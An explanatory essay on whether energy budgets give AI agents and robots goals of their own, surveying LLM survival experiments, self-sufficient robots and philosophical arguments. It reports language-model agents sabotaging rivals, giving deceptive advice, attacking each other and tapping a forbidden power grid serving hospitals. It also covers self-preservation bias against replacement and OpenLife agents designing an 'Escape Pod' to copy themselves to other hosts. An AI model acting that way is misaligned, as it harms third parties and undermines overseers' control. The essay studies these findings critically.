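With the penalty, each token used three times as much energy, but Qwen3.5-9B still wrote about as much. It used 451 units a round, so even a correct answer to a medium question, which earned 500, barely replaced the energy it used. The prompt included the energy rate per token, the agent's energy level and a warning about running out, yet none of the models seems to have used fewer tokens in response to the rate.

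The agents did adapt in other ways. When the researchers removed the record of past rounds, hard questions rose from 38 to 57 per cent of attempts in the competitive setting, so the agents had evidently been using past failures to choose more carefully. Energy had a much clearer effect on which questions they chose than on how long they thought.

### Dying for the group

In the cooperative version, each agent was told to maximise "the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined" instead of its own energy. No agent had donated in the competitive version, but 29 per cent of Gemma4-E4B's actions were now donations, almost always to one of the two larger models. Gemma4-E4B ran out of energy in two of the five cooperative runs and in none of the competitive ones.

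These donations usually lowered the group's total, because Qwen3.5-9B earned only about 36 units for every 100 it used after being revived. The donors may have miscalculated, or followed a general habit of helping whoever is in trouble. Either way, changing the stated goal was enough to make some agents risk their own survival, which would be unlikely if they had a strong survival instinct of their own.

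Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B ever used this sabotage option, four times in all, and only under competition. Sabotage used up the agent's action for the round, so the agent gave up a chance to earn. Agents were more willing to give each other bad advice. Under competition, they more often recommended a question they avoided themselves to several rivals, who would then have to split the reward.

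The study can't show that a need for energy creates goals, because the prompt made staying active the agents' primary motivation and specified what they should maximise. It can show how agents pursue a goal they already have when thinking about it uses a lot of energy, but only roughly, because it used small models and five runs per setting.

### Does more scarcity change behaviour?

A better test of the shaping claim changes the energy drain and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) did this with 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent needed a fixed amount of food per turn, and the prompt contained no advice on strategy. Trade peaked at 29 completed trades when the food requirement was 5 units. Agents completed 11 and 12 trades in two runs at 2 units, 12 at 4, 16 at 6 and 8 at 7.

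Pasichnyk compares this to a pattern from psychology in which performance is best under moderate stress. But the game at 7 units ended after 20 turns because the agents had died, while the game at 5 units lasted 60. The agents made 0.40 trades per turn at 7 units and 0.48 at 5, compared with about 0.19 at 2. Most of the drop in total trades at high pressure therefore comes from the shorter game, and the peak comes from a single run.

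Fighting didn't depend on severe scarcity either, since the agents attacked each other 76 and 85 times in the two easiest games. Two other Claude models never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials, so a tendency seen in one simulated world may not appear in another, even within the same family of models.

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of a model had to survive 13 turns, losing one unit of power each turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which the prompt said supplied hospitals and homes. In two of the three conditions, the agents started with enough power to last the whole game, which provides a useful comparison with scarcity.

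Some models tapped the grid even when they had no need to, up to 36 times in one simulation. Mohammadi and Yavari tested models both with and without scarcity, so we can separate the effect of scarcity from what the models do anyway. Scarcity substantially increased tapping in nearly half of the 11 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B hardly ever tapped the grid in any condition. So scarcity changes what some models do, but the choice of model matters at least as much.

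### Showing a model its own energy level

*Metabolic Self-Organization* describes a May 2026 experiment in which Li gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a limited energy budget for generating tokens. The amount of energy used depended on an estimate of variational free energy, a measure from Friston's theory that is lower when input is more predictable. When the model's input included its remaining energy, it survived for more than 31 steps instead of about 20. When Li removed this feedback, the model collapsed within 13 steps. Li concludes that "existential vulnerability" can give rise to agency.

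Adding information about energy to the input changed what the model wrote, and that change made its energy budget last longer. This resembles regulation. But the model faced the same risk of running out in both versions. The difference between 20 and 31 steps comes from the extra text, so we can't attribute it to vulnerability alone.

Another of Li's results makes the comparison with hunger less convincing. The free-energy measure varied with the amount of energy left, with a slope of 0.0043 without feedback but only 0.0004 with it, which Li describes as "constant frugality". Hunger depends on how low the store is. A model that is equally frugal at every energy level may be responding more to the presence of an energy message than to the number in it.

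If predictable text uses less energy, a status line that appears at every step could also reduce energy use just by making the text more repetitive. An experimenter could test both explanations by showing the model a constant number, a number from another run, or a line of the same length about the weather. If the model survives just as long with the line about the weather, it isn't monitoring its energy.

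### Where could the behaviour come from?

Masumori and Ikegami think that their agents learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. There is good evidence that text alone can have this effect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models with no energy budget that were trained on answers treating the model's own continued operation as worth preserving. An automated auditor talked to the trained models in 36 scenarios. Self-preservation was strongest after training on answers with a first-person stake, and weaker after training on answers that recommended continued operation only for practical reasons.

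Longer prompts may also bring out such material. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that 10 of 12 models used more self-preservation language when the prompt was longer. However, this result concerns what models write about themselves, and a model can use such language without acting to preserve itself.

Imitation explains where the behaviour came from, much as natural selection explains why bacteria swim towards sugar. Once running, an agent may still seek energy persistently and find its way round obstacles. But the energy budget only triggered this tendency and didn't create it.

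Following instructions is a simpler explanation wherever the prompt tells agents to survive, as in the studies by Hansen, Akkil and Mohammadi and their colleagues. It may even explain the behavior of Masumori and Ikegami's foragers. Companies train these models to work out what a user wants, and a prompt containing food, enemies and a rule about death looks like a request to play a game well.

A model might also be playing a character. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) practically requires this by asking the model for both "superficial thoughts" to show to users and "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". To comply, the model has to write a character with something to hide. Role-play should vary with the character the prompt suggests, whereas a general habit learned from human writing should persist when the setting changes. By that test, GPT-4o's response to the word "game" looks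 more like role-play and Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged attack rate looks more like a habit, although six trials are too few to settle either case.

Larger tests of wording support the same conclusion, though they involve no energy budget. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models favoured self-preservation in decisions about replacing an AI system. One reasoning model, a version of Qwen, had a self-preservation rate of 33.2 per cent, which fell to 16.7 per cent when the prompt added that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one. Unlike a bacterium's needs, the model's bias depended partly on how the successor was described.

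Researchers have not settled on any of these explanations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two prominent studies of self-preservation in language models and concluded that role-play, persona enactment and instruction-following all remained possible explanations. Both studies used dramatic scenarios with an obvious threat, as do most of the energy experiments.

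An energy limit can also change a population's average behavior without changing how the surviving agents behave. At the start of Hansen and colleagues' competitive runs, the five agents generated an average of about 6,000 tokens each per round. After the two largest ran out of energy, the remaining three averaged about 4,100. Each survivor was still writing as much as before, so the lower average does not show that the agents had learned to save energy. The same drop would occur even if the agents knew nothing about energy.

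### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most obvious control is to change the names. An experimenter could call energy "Q", call food "tokens of type B", and replace "you die" with "you receive no further turns". Masumori and Ikegami tried a smaller change in preliminary trials, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and saw similar behaviour. But the prompt still contained the word "energy" and the warning about death, so it still suggested a struggle for survival.

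With neutral names, a model that has no goal has no reason to collect Q. We would learn more by giving it a task, such as sorting 100 items at one item per turn, with enough Q for only 20 turns. A model that understands the rules should collect Q because it needs more turns to finish. If it stops collecting after it has sorted the last item, Q was an instrumental goal. If it keeps collecting, with no work left to do and no mention of life or death, its behavior becomes much harder to explain as imitation or a response to instructions.

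Swapping the names would be a harsher test. Suppose the prompt truthfully explains that "waste" keeps the agent running and "food" drains it. The model will then collect waste if it works from the rules, or food if it follows familiar associations.

Hiding the energy budget from the model would give a baseline. The program would drain energy and remove agents as usual, but the prompt would mention neither energy nor death. Because the model's weights are fixed, the drain could affect its behaviour only by changing something else in the prompt, for example when a neighbour disappeared. If the agent still walked onto food squares as often as it did when the prompt described the budget, its foraging would have little to do with needing energy. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria need no description of their metabolism, because it changes their movement directly.

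The opposite control keeps the warning about death but never removes any agents. For a model with fixed weights, we can predict the result without running it. The same text gives each possible action the same probability, so until the energy counter reaches zero, the agents will share, attack and write anxious messages as often as they do when the threat is real. The warning affects their behavior as text, whether or not it is true. This applies even to the later agents of Masumori and colleagues, whose energy balance depends on the real computation they use, if an invented balance would look the same in their input.

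The real outcome matters only if it affects later behaviour, through learning, selection or a record that the agent can read. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built an agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. To separate skill at persuasion from the use of persuasion to survive, they compared a version whose simulated body stays damaged with one whose body is reset. After a reset, the agent's words still influenced its partner but no longer affected how long the agent would last.

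Chen and Chen also classify Masumori and Ikegami's foragers as precarious because acting uses energy and a forager with no energy dies. This condition is much weaker than what Jonas's followers mean by precariousness, since no part of the forager decays or is repaired by its activity.

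## What happens when a machine must obtain its own power or money?

The agents in the last chapter's grids and towns lose energy only because a program lowers a number. A robot's battery runs down whether or not anyone programs it to, and a commercial language model stops running if nobody pays for it. Since the 1940s, engineers have worked on how robots can obtain their own power.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

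Elmer and Elsie, the robot tortoises that Grey Walter showed to the press in 1949, each had a photocell for an eye, two motors, and two valves that amplified the photocell's signal. They approached moderate light and avoided bright light. Walter planned to use this behavior to make them recharge, by putting a battery charger in a hutch with a 20-watt lamp, which was bright enough to repel a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers would weaken, so the tortoise would react to the lamp as if it were dimmer and drive into the hutch. The charger would hold it there until the battery was full and the lamp repelled it again.

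The state of the battery directly changes how the tortoise responds to light, without a fuel gauge or a rule about hunger. This is much like Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria, in which the amount of catalyst changes how often they tumble.

A BBC newsreel commentator said in 1950 that Elsie, one of Grey Walter's robot tortoises, ran home to her hutch when her batteries began to fail. But Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, found no record of the whole recharging cycle succeeding, and concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering so that she would drive straight home for the film. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left alone, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but no new charger. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), neither a restored tortoise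 nor modern replicas have shown the recharging behaviour, although finer adjustment might produce it.

### The fungus-eater

Walter's tortoises only wandered about and recharged. In 1962 the psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that also had a job, collecting uranium ore for its owners on a distant planet. It runs on fungi that grow there. Everything it does, including thinking, uses energy, and it stops permanently if it runs out of fungus.

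*Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) explains that Toda gave ore a value of its own but gave fungus only an "induced" value, because fungus lets the robot collect more ore, so eating is an instrumental goal. Wawerla also found a flaw in Toda's story, which sets no limit on how much fungus the robot can store. The robot could therefore gather all the fungus first and then collect ore for the rest of its life. With a limited store, the robot would have to keep choosing between the two.

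The robot also needs a reason to work, since nothing in Toda's story makes ore worth more today than next year. Pfeifer (1994) built robots that he called "New Fungus Eaters", after Toda's. In one version, the owner dismisses the robot if it collects ore too slowly, so it can fail by starving or by losing its job. Without some such arrangement, nothing explains why the robot does anything. Wawerla quotes Pfeifer as saying that "there is no need for it to do anything" about an earlier robot, which learned to avoid obstacles but could not feed itself.

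### Dividing time between work and fuel

The biologist David McFarland studied how a robot should divide its time between working and refuelling. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, called this alternation a basic cycle and showed that a simple rule could manage two resources. The robot multiplies its shortage of each resource by the strength of nearby signals for that resource, then pursues the resource with the larger product. Suppose it lacks 3 units of fuel and 5 units of water, and the signal is 0.5 for fuel and 0.2 for water. The products are 1.5 for fuel and 1 for water, so the robot goes for fuel.

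This rule ignores the time and energy the robot loses when it switches between activities. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, included these losses in a model of a robot with one charger and one work site, and tested the model on a simulated version of a real robot. The battery holds 2.8 ampere-hours, or 10,080 ampere-seconds. The robot charges at 2 amperes, uses 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, and takes about 85 seconds to drive between the charger and the work site.

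Each trip uses $2 \times 85 = 170$ ampere-seconds. If the robot arrives at the charger with an empty battery and charges for $t_c$ seconds, it can then work for

$$t_w = \frac{2t_c - 2 \times 170}{4} = \frac{t_c}{2} - 85 \ \text{seconds}$$

before it has to leave. The results for several charging times are:

| Charging time | Working time | Whole cycle | Share of time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
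| 170 seconds | None | 5.7 minutes | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 22% |
| 30 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 46.4 minutes | 29% |
| 84 minutes (full) | 40.6 minutes | 127.4 minutes | 32% |

A robot that charges for 170 seconds gets just enough energy to drive to work and back, with none left for working. If it charges for longer, it can work, and driving uses a smaller share of its energy. It must always spend less than a third of its time working, because each minute of work needs two minutes of charging, not counting the charging needed for the drive.

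The model also gives a definite answer to when the robot should stop working, which is when it has 170 ampere-seconds left, or 1.7 per cent of a full battery. If it leaves earlier, it puts off work it could have done now. If it leaves later, it stops somewhere on the way to the charger. (The simulated trips varied by up to 6 seconds, so a real robot would need a small margin.)

Urgency can change both answers. Suppose the value of a second's work halves every 12 minutes, as it might in a rescue. A robot that goes back for a full charge can't start work again for 87 minutes, by which time the work has lost more than 99 per cent of its value. Everything it could do from then on, however long it lasted, would be worth about 6 seconds of work now. If the robot instead used the energy it had saved for the trip, it could work for another 42 seconds immediately. It should therefore keep working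 until its energy runs out, even though it will never work again.

But if the robot could charge for only 10 minutes at a time, it would be back at work in 13 minutes, and its future work would be worth about 150 seconds of work now, so it should go home to charge. Wawerla and Vaughan show in general that charging fully is not always best, and that letting the battery run flat is sometimes rational.

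The robot has the same body, battery and charger in the urgent job as in the ordinary one. Its "will to live" depends on how fast the work loses value, which the owner can adjust to control the robot. The energy budget determines what the robot must do to keep working, but whether that is worth doing depends on the job. Wawerla and Vaughan write that the robot and its owner "are indifferent to the lifespan of the robot", and they see this as a basic difference between robots and animals.

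### EcoBot

A robot that uses a charger relies on equipment somebody built for it. A research group in Bristol wanted robots that could live on food from their surroundings, so it powered a series of them, called EcoBots, with microbial fuel cells. In one chamber of each cell, bacteria break down food and release electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through a wire to a second electrode, and this current powers the robot. Hydrogen ions cross a membrane into the other chamber. In later designs, they combine there with the electrons and oxygen from the air to form water.

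Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, in *Energetically Autonomous Robots*, describe EcoBot I, a robot with no battery whose microbial fuel cells ran on glucose. A single cell of this kind produced less than 70 millionths of a watt, so the robot had to store charge until it had enough for a short burst of movement, a pattern the researchers call "pulsed behaviour". The cells also needed an added chemical to carry electrons from the bacteria to the electrode, and this chemical degraded after three or four weeks.

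EcoBot II ran on dead flies and bacteria from sewage sludge. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues first drained its eight fuel cells to a low current, so that leftover nutrients would not power the robot, and then put one fly in each. The robot moved for 2 or 3 seconds about every 14 minutes, covering 2 or 3 centimetres each time, and took six hours to travel 50 centimetres. In longer tests it ran for an average of 11 days on those eight flies and travelled about 2 metres.

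Energy therefore controlled when EcoBot II moved, and kept it still more than 99 per cent of the time. It didn't affect where the robot went, because the robot steered towards a lamp, which gave it no food. The robot also used its stored charge to measure the temperature and send the result by radio. While waiting, it didn't look for flies or do anything else, and the researchers had to moisten its electrodes by hand once a day for the first five days of the long runs.

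EcoBot III had an artificial gut that let it take in food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) reports that it ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure required human help. It extracted only about 1 per cent of the chemical energy in its food, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010). The review *Microbial fuel cells* calls it the first self-sustainable robot of its kind, which is a fair description of its feeding, though its mechanics still depended on human help.

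An EcoBot's bacteria do have a metabolism in the biologist's sense, and the researchers took care not to starve them to death while draining the fuel cells. If they died, the robot would need a new culture, whereas a tortoise with a flat battery needs only a charge. But the bacteria maintain only themselves. They don't repair the robot's motors or plastic frame, or control its steering. Ieropoulos and colleagues hope for an "artificial symbiosis" in which the robot brings the bacteria food and they give it power. EcoBot II got power from its bacteria, but people had to bring the flies they fed on.

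In a later robot, the energy store also controlled feeding. The Row-bot is a small swimming robot with a soft mouth and a single fuel cell as its stomach. When the voltage of its storage capacitor reaches a set level, the robot swims and takes in fresh fluid. *Neural Networks Predicting Microbial Fuel Cells Output for Soft Robotics Applications* proposes predicting how the voltage will change after each meal, so that the robot can choose the best time for the next one. The designer would still decide what counts as best.

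Power remains the main obstacle for small robots. *Bioelectricity harvesting from microorganism*, a review of attempts to get electricity from fungi, names the lack of a suitable long-lasting, renewable source as a central challenge. Simulation avoids this obstacle, and *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes how Lowe and colleagues simulated a microbial fuel cell as a robot's metabolism and evolved controllers under its limits. The simulated robots evolved a simple way of moving a camera in anticipation, which is more than any EcoBot did with its real fuel cells.

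### An agent "choosing to live"

*Energentic Intelligence* (Karagöz, 2025) proposes machines whose only aim is to keep running. They would gather energy, avoid overheating, and cut back on computation when conditions were poor. The paper includes plans for a cheap solar-powered device but no hardware, and its evidence comes from a small grid-world simulation.

At each step, the simulated agent can move, compute or do nothing. Energy and temperature vary from place to place, and the agent fails if it runs out of energy or gets too hot. Karagöz compares three policies over about eight plotted steps. An agent that always computes at the same rate fails by step 5. One that only gathers energy survives but never computes. The third, trained to balance gathering, computing and cooling, survives and does some computing.

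Karagöz's agent learned by standard reinforcement learning, from a reward that Karagöz had adjusted to favour safe energy levels and temperatures. As with Yoshida's agents, the designer chose survival as the target, although Karagöz calls the result "an agent choosing to live" and its behaviour "not reward-seeking, but life-seeking".

The agent that only gathers energy is another problem for this interpretation. If only survival mattered, that agent would have done well. Karagöz says that it abandons its purpose by never computing, so it must have a purpose besides survival, which the designer supplied. The paper acknowledges the general problem that an agent rewarded only for staying viable may do as little as possible forever.

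### From blockchain to OpenLife

Software can pay for the computing it uses. In 2024 Masumori, Norihiro Maruyama and Ikegami published a "self-replicating and self-employed" smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, which charges a fee for each operation. Masumori and colleagues describe the project as a search for the minimal conditions under which an economic agent could live for itself, by obtaining resources and copying itself. OpenLife extends the idea to language models that can write, use websites and talk to people.

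Its six agents ran for about twelve weeks up to mid-June 2026, with no assigned task. Each consists of a language model, which retains nothing between sessions, and a set of files and stored memories that the agent reads when it wakes. A timer wakes it at regular intervals, initially every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents at first, and the first agent, which later named itself sami, spent most of its daily budget overnight on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and later let the agents set it themselves.

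Masumori and colleagues give two reasons why no agent earned enough to outlast the initial 600 dollars. Websites require phone numbers and tests designed to keep software out, so the agents had few ways to earn money. The agents were also much worse at finding useful work for themselves than at solving problems somebody gave them. A language model labelled one of the main themes in sami's memory "Monetization Dead Ends". On 9 May the researchers started the allowance of 15 dollars a day.

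Around day 79, sami put 20 of its essays into a short book and offered it for sale. A stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars on day 85. This was the first income any of the agents had earned on its own, and it equalled a third of one day's allowance. An agent called uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv made animations out of text characters, but this work earned nothing. The budget was supposed to make survival the agents' central concern, but they evidently still did a lot that didn't help them survive longer.

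### What changed during the twelve weeks

Masumori and colleagues analysed about 10,500 messages that the agents posted in a shared chat. They counted a message as a reaction if anybody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first, almost all the messages were reactions. Spontaneous messages began to rise steeply in late April. After the allowance began in May, the agents wrote less in total, but a large share of their messages remained spontaneous.

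The budget is a poor explanation for the rise, because the agents already had one back when they mostly just reacted. Their instructions changed in late April, when the developers removed defaults that discouraged self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life rather than assistants. Masumori and colleagues say that this change plausibly caused much of the shift, but that they can't cleanly separate its effects from behaviour that emerged by itself. The agents could also come across the researchers' ideas about artificial life online.

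The counting method is a smaller problem. When a chat is quieter, more messages follow a 15-minute gap, so the spontaneous share can rise even if no agent shows more initiative. This matters most for the weeks after the allowance began.

The agents also grew more different from one another. The researchers converted each agent's writing into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how well each agent's writing formed its own cluster. For unprompted writing, the separation was close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. In conversation it stayed near zero throughout, because the agents adopted a common style.

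Two of the agents ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on Gemma, so some difference between them is unsurprising. The increase over time is more interesting, but the agents' growing memory could explain it even without a budget. An agent that has written about music will read about music in its memory when it next runs, and is then likely to write more about it. The researchers would have to run copies of the same model with the same instructions, some with a budget and some without, to find out whether the need for money contributes.

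### Who supplies, repairs and stops the machine?

McFarland distinguishes self-sufficiency from autonomy. A self-sufficient machine meets its own essential needs over a long period, while an autonomous one is organised so that outsiders can't learn enough about it to control it. Wawerla gives the Mars rovers as an example of machines that are self-sufficient but not autonomous, since they collect their own solar energy but move only when mission control tells them to. He argues that a machine can't be autonomous without being self-sufficient, however, because if it relies on people to refuel it, they have a means of controlling it.

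EcoBot III came closer to self-sufficiency than OpenLife's agents, which have done more to maintain themselves:

| | EcoBot III | OpenLife's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it? | Researchers provide sludge, and the robot takes it in and digests it | Researchers pay almost everything |
| Who repairs it? | Researchers | Mostly researchers, though the agents edit their own files and request changes to the system |
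| Who can stop it? | Anyone who can reach it | Researchers, who can halt any agent |
| What happens if the supply ends? | The bacteria starve and the motors stop | The model calls stop, but the model and the agent's files remain |

In both cases, the closest thing to self-repair is the agent's editing of its files. At the start of each session, the agent reads a description of itself that it has partly written, and what it writes during that session shapes the next one. In this limited sense, the agent rebuilds something it depends on, but it doesn't build or repair its language model or the computers that run the model.

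The two kinds of machine also differ in how firm their limits are. EcoBot III stopped when its mechanism failed, even though its makers wanted it to keep running. OpenLife's limit stopped applying as soon as the researchers introduced the allowance.

Masumori and colleagues suggest that this dependence on people might help keep such agents safe. The agents have designed a scheme called Escape Pod to depend less on any single computer. If one agent's host fails, the other agents must agree that the agent is dead before an encrypted copy of it may move to another computer, where somebody would still have to pay for its first computation.

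## Is an energy budget enough to give a machine goals of its own?

When an OpenLife agent can't pay for its next model call, its files stay on a disk and its language model remains available to anyone who pays. If money arrives a month later, the agent can carry on where it stopped. Feeding a bacterium a month after it starved does nothing, because the parts that would have used the food have broken down. This difference is the basis of most arguments that an energy budget can't give a machine goals of its own.

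### The case against

Grimbly and colleagues' forager lives on a 6-by-6 grid and has three counters, for hunger, thirst and oxygen. It dies when any counter crosses its lethal limit, but this only ends the episode. The program that chose its moves is undamaged, and the researchers can start another episode with the same program and the counters reset.

The counters may not matter to the forager even though it senses them and acts on them. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss a robot with two inputs that its designer labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs help produce the robot's behaviour, but Froese and Ziemke think that calling this a desire to drink is a metaphor at best, because the added inputs only make the path from sensors to motors more complicated. If the programmer renamed the thirst input "channel 2", the robot would behave the same way.

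The renaming proves less than it seems to, because renaming a nerve cell wouldn't change a dog's behaviour either. The dog and the robot differ in what their thirst signals track. The dog's signal tracks a shortage of water, and the nerve cells that carry it need water themselves, whereas the robot's signal tracks a number that has no effect on how well its circuits work.

In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue that using electricity in a data centre does not give a language model a metabolism. They define metabolism as the activity by which a system maintains its own structure and boundary, whereas the electricity drives a calculation that does nothing to maintain the chips. They also ask where such an AI would end, since it might be one chip, the whole building or a network across several continents, and it isn't clear whether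 to include the power station. An organism has a clear boundary because it maintains a skin or membrane.

Training can now give AI systems goals that nobody wrote down. Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that this doesn't make the goals the system's own, because training only adjusts the weights on hardware that stays the same, whereas an embryo builds its own body. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, similarly contrast a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct data with *E. coli*. The network finds its own internal variables, but its designers assigned the objective of reconstructing the data accurately. *E. coli* reacts to rising temperature by turning down its genes for respiration before oxygen runs low, and when warmth stops predicting a loss of oxygen, the bacteria can evolve to weaken the response.

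This example doesn't separate the two cases very well, because natural selection revises the bacterium's response much as training revises a network's weights. A history of outside shaping therefore can't disqualify the network from having goals of its own. The bacterium differs because its response also helps preserve the machinery that produces it.

Jaeger (2023) makes the most general version of the negative case in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Engineers separate software from hardware as completely as they can, so that one computer can run any program. Cells have no such separation. Genes specify enzymes, and some of those enzymes read the genes, as if a computer's tape included instructions for building the tape reader. The genes don't specify everything, because proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical conditions, which the whole cell has to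 maintain. Jaeger argues that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to be embodied in this way.

Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else, such as a programmer. He also argues that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, because everything they work with is already in a formal language. This second claim now looks wrong, since people give language-model agents vague requests every day and get useful work back. But he could still be right about whose goals algorithms serve, since even a very capable system may do nothing to maintain the hardware it runs on.

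### Copies and backups

Jaeger adds that an algorithm doesn't use energy to persist, and that it can be "stored, erased, and reloaded indefinitely". But being able to restore a system only makes its loss less final. It doesn't show that the system needs nothing or has nothing to lose. Clinics store frozen embryos for years, and the embryos still have needs once thawed. Similarly, if a machine could rebuild dead bacteria atom by atom, living bacteria would still need sugar.

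The way a program is backed up is evidence about who maintains it. A program restored from a copy persists because an operator kept the copy, found a computer and started it running. If a program instead rented its own storage, checked its copies for errors and paid for all this from its earnings, copying would be part of its self-maintenance, and the ability to make copies would count in favour of its having goals. Ray's Tierra programs copied their own code, but Ray supplied the memory and processor time. OpenLife's Escape Pod would go a little further by having agents restart one another, but it would still need outside money.

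Copying also makes it harder to say what has the goal. Bekkers and Ciaunica ask whether a language model dies every time it finishes computing an output. If the agent is a single run of the model, it ends many times aday, however much money it has. If the agent is a stored file, running out of money doesn't harm it. An empty budget threatens the agent only if the agent is a continuing pattern of starting up, reading its notes, acting and rewriting the notes. This reasonably describes OpenLife's agents, and their activity does stop when the money runs out. But the notes remain, so anyone with money and access to the files can start the pattern again.

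### Does real agency require hunger?

*AGI Needs Hunger* accepts much of this criticism of existing AI and proposes to build something different. It says current systems pursue "externally specified objectives without intrinsic pressure to persist, adapt, or care". It predicts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will need "artificial hunger", an internal pressure to obtain energy, modelled on metabolism. It argues that a machine without this pressure won't have real agency, self-directed learning or consciousness. The paper outlines how to design such a machine and derives falsifiable predictions. Karagöz similarly holds that energy should help determine how a machine thinks, and not just be a quantity to minimise.

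Self-directed learning is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers could train the same learner with and without hunger and compare what it explores when nobody gives it a task. Programs rewarded for novelty already explore without an energy budget, which is a reason to doubt that hunger is necessary. Hunger may still lead a learner to explore more useful things, but that result would support only the shaping claim.

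Some machines already show signs of agency without anything like hunger. By late 2026, language-model agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In ordinary use they have no store to refill. Their tokens may be limited, but finishing the job doesn't replenish them. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries another repair, and if a tool is missing, it looks for a substitute. Fulda recognises goal-directed behaviour by this kind of persistence and plasticity. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials, three models followed their instructions into poison every time, so they evidently didn't need a concern for survival to keep at a task.

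A machine therefore doesn't need hunger to pursue a goal through a long series of obstacles. People who think agency requires hunger can reply that the goal belongs to the user, so this isn't *real* agency. That may be right, but the reply is about whose goals machines pursue, not what they can do. Once "real agency" means having goals that come from one's own needs, no feat of programming or planning could count against their view, and they have to defend it with philosophical argument.

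The proposal also has to answer Froese and Ziemke. An engineer who gives a machine a number that falls as it computes, and trains the machine to keep the number high, has specified one more objective from outside. Li calls ordinary language models "dissipative tools decoupled from existential constraints" and tries to change this by giving a small model a finite energy budget. But the model's weights and the computer that runs them are undamaged after every collapse. Artificial hunger would escape *AGI Needs Hunger*'s criticism of existing systems only if going hungry damaged the machinery that responds to it.

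### Norms inside a simulation

The argument so far assumes that the damage must be physical. Functionalists disagree, because they hold that having a goal depends on how a system is organised, not what it is made of. A forum post, *Questioning Computationalism*, records a typical first reaction to the idea that intelligence may require striving for energy: "Surely we can just simulate competition at the software level." The writer later saw more merit in the idea but did not settle on a view.

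Whether simulating something produces the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums. Boden treats simulated metabolism like the storm, because there is no actual glucose in the computer. Goals could still be more like sums, because Jonas's followers derive an organism's norms from the way its processes sustain one another, and a program can reproduce that organisation. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell needs more food when its autocatalyst runs low, and this need follows from its reactions just as it would in a test tube.

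The functionalist reply gets some support from its opponents. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept in principle that a system made of silicon or sulphur would qualify if it built and maintained itself, though they would call it a new form of life. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate the circular organisation of a living thing, and mentions systems in which an operation can rewrite the rules of its own program. He also cites arguments, going back to the biologist Robert Rosen, that any simulation of an organism must leave something out. But a model can leave out a great deal and still contain a norm. For example, Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell is a single equation, yet it has a survival threshold that nobody explicitly programmed.

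The reply also applies to the objection that somebody designed the rules. Even if chemists assembled a living cell from molecules they had chosen, poison would still be bad for it.

Functionalists still have to explain which of the simulated agents that can die have goals of their own. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a simulated agent with several needs that it must meet separately. When the agent infers wrongly how to meet them, it "moves toward its own oblivion", which the paper says registers as distress. The paper also concedes that the agent is similar in many ways to any program that learns to play a computer game. Characters in computer games often die too, but few people would say that each of them had a goal of its own.

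### What the programmer can change

One way to sort these cases is by how much a programmer would have to change to keep the agent from dying. For Masumori and Ikegami's forager, the programmer would only have to delete the rule that removes it when its energy reaches zero.

Unlike the forager, Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria have no separate rule that makes starvation bad for them. To protect a starving bacterium, the programmer would have to change how its catalyst forms or decays. But the catalyst also controls how often the bacterium tumbles, so the change would alter its movement too. The norm against starving is part of how the bacterium works, which makes the functionalist's case much stronger for the bacteria than for the forager.

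A functionalist might find a self-sustaining loop in the forager too. The model's choices keep the counter above zero, and the program keeps calling the model while the counter stays there. But the counter affects the calls only through the program's rule about zero, and neither the model nor the counter does anything to maintain that rule.

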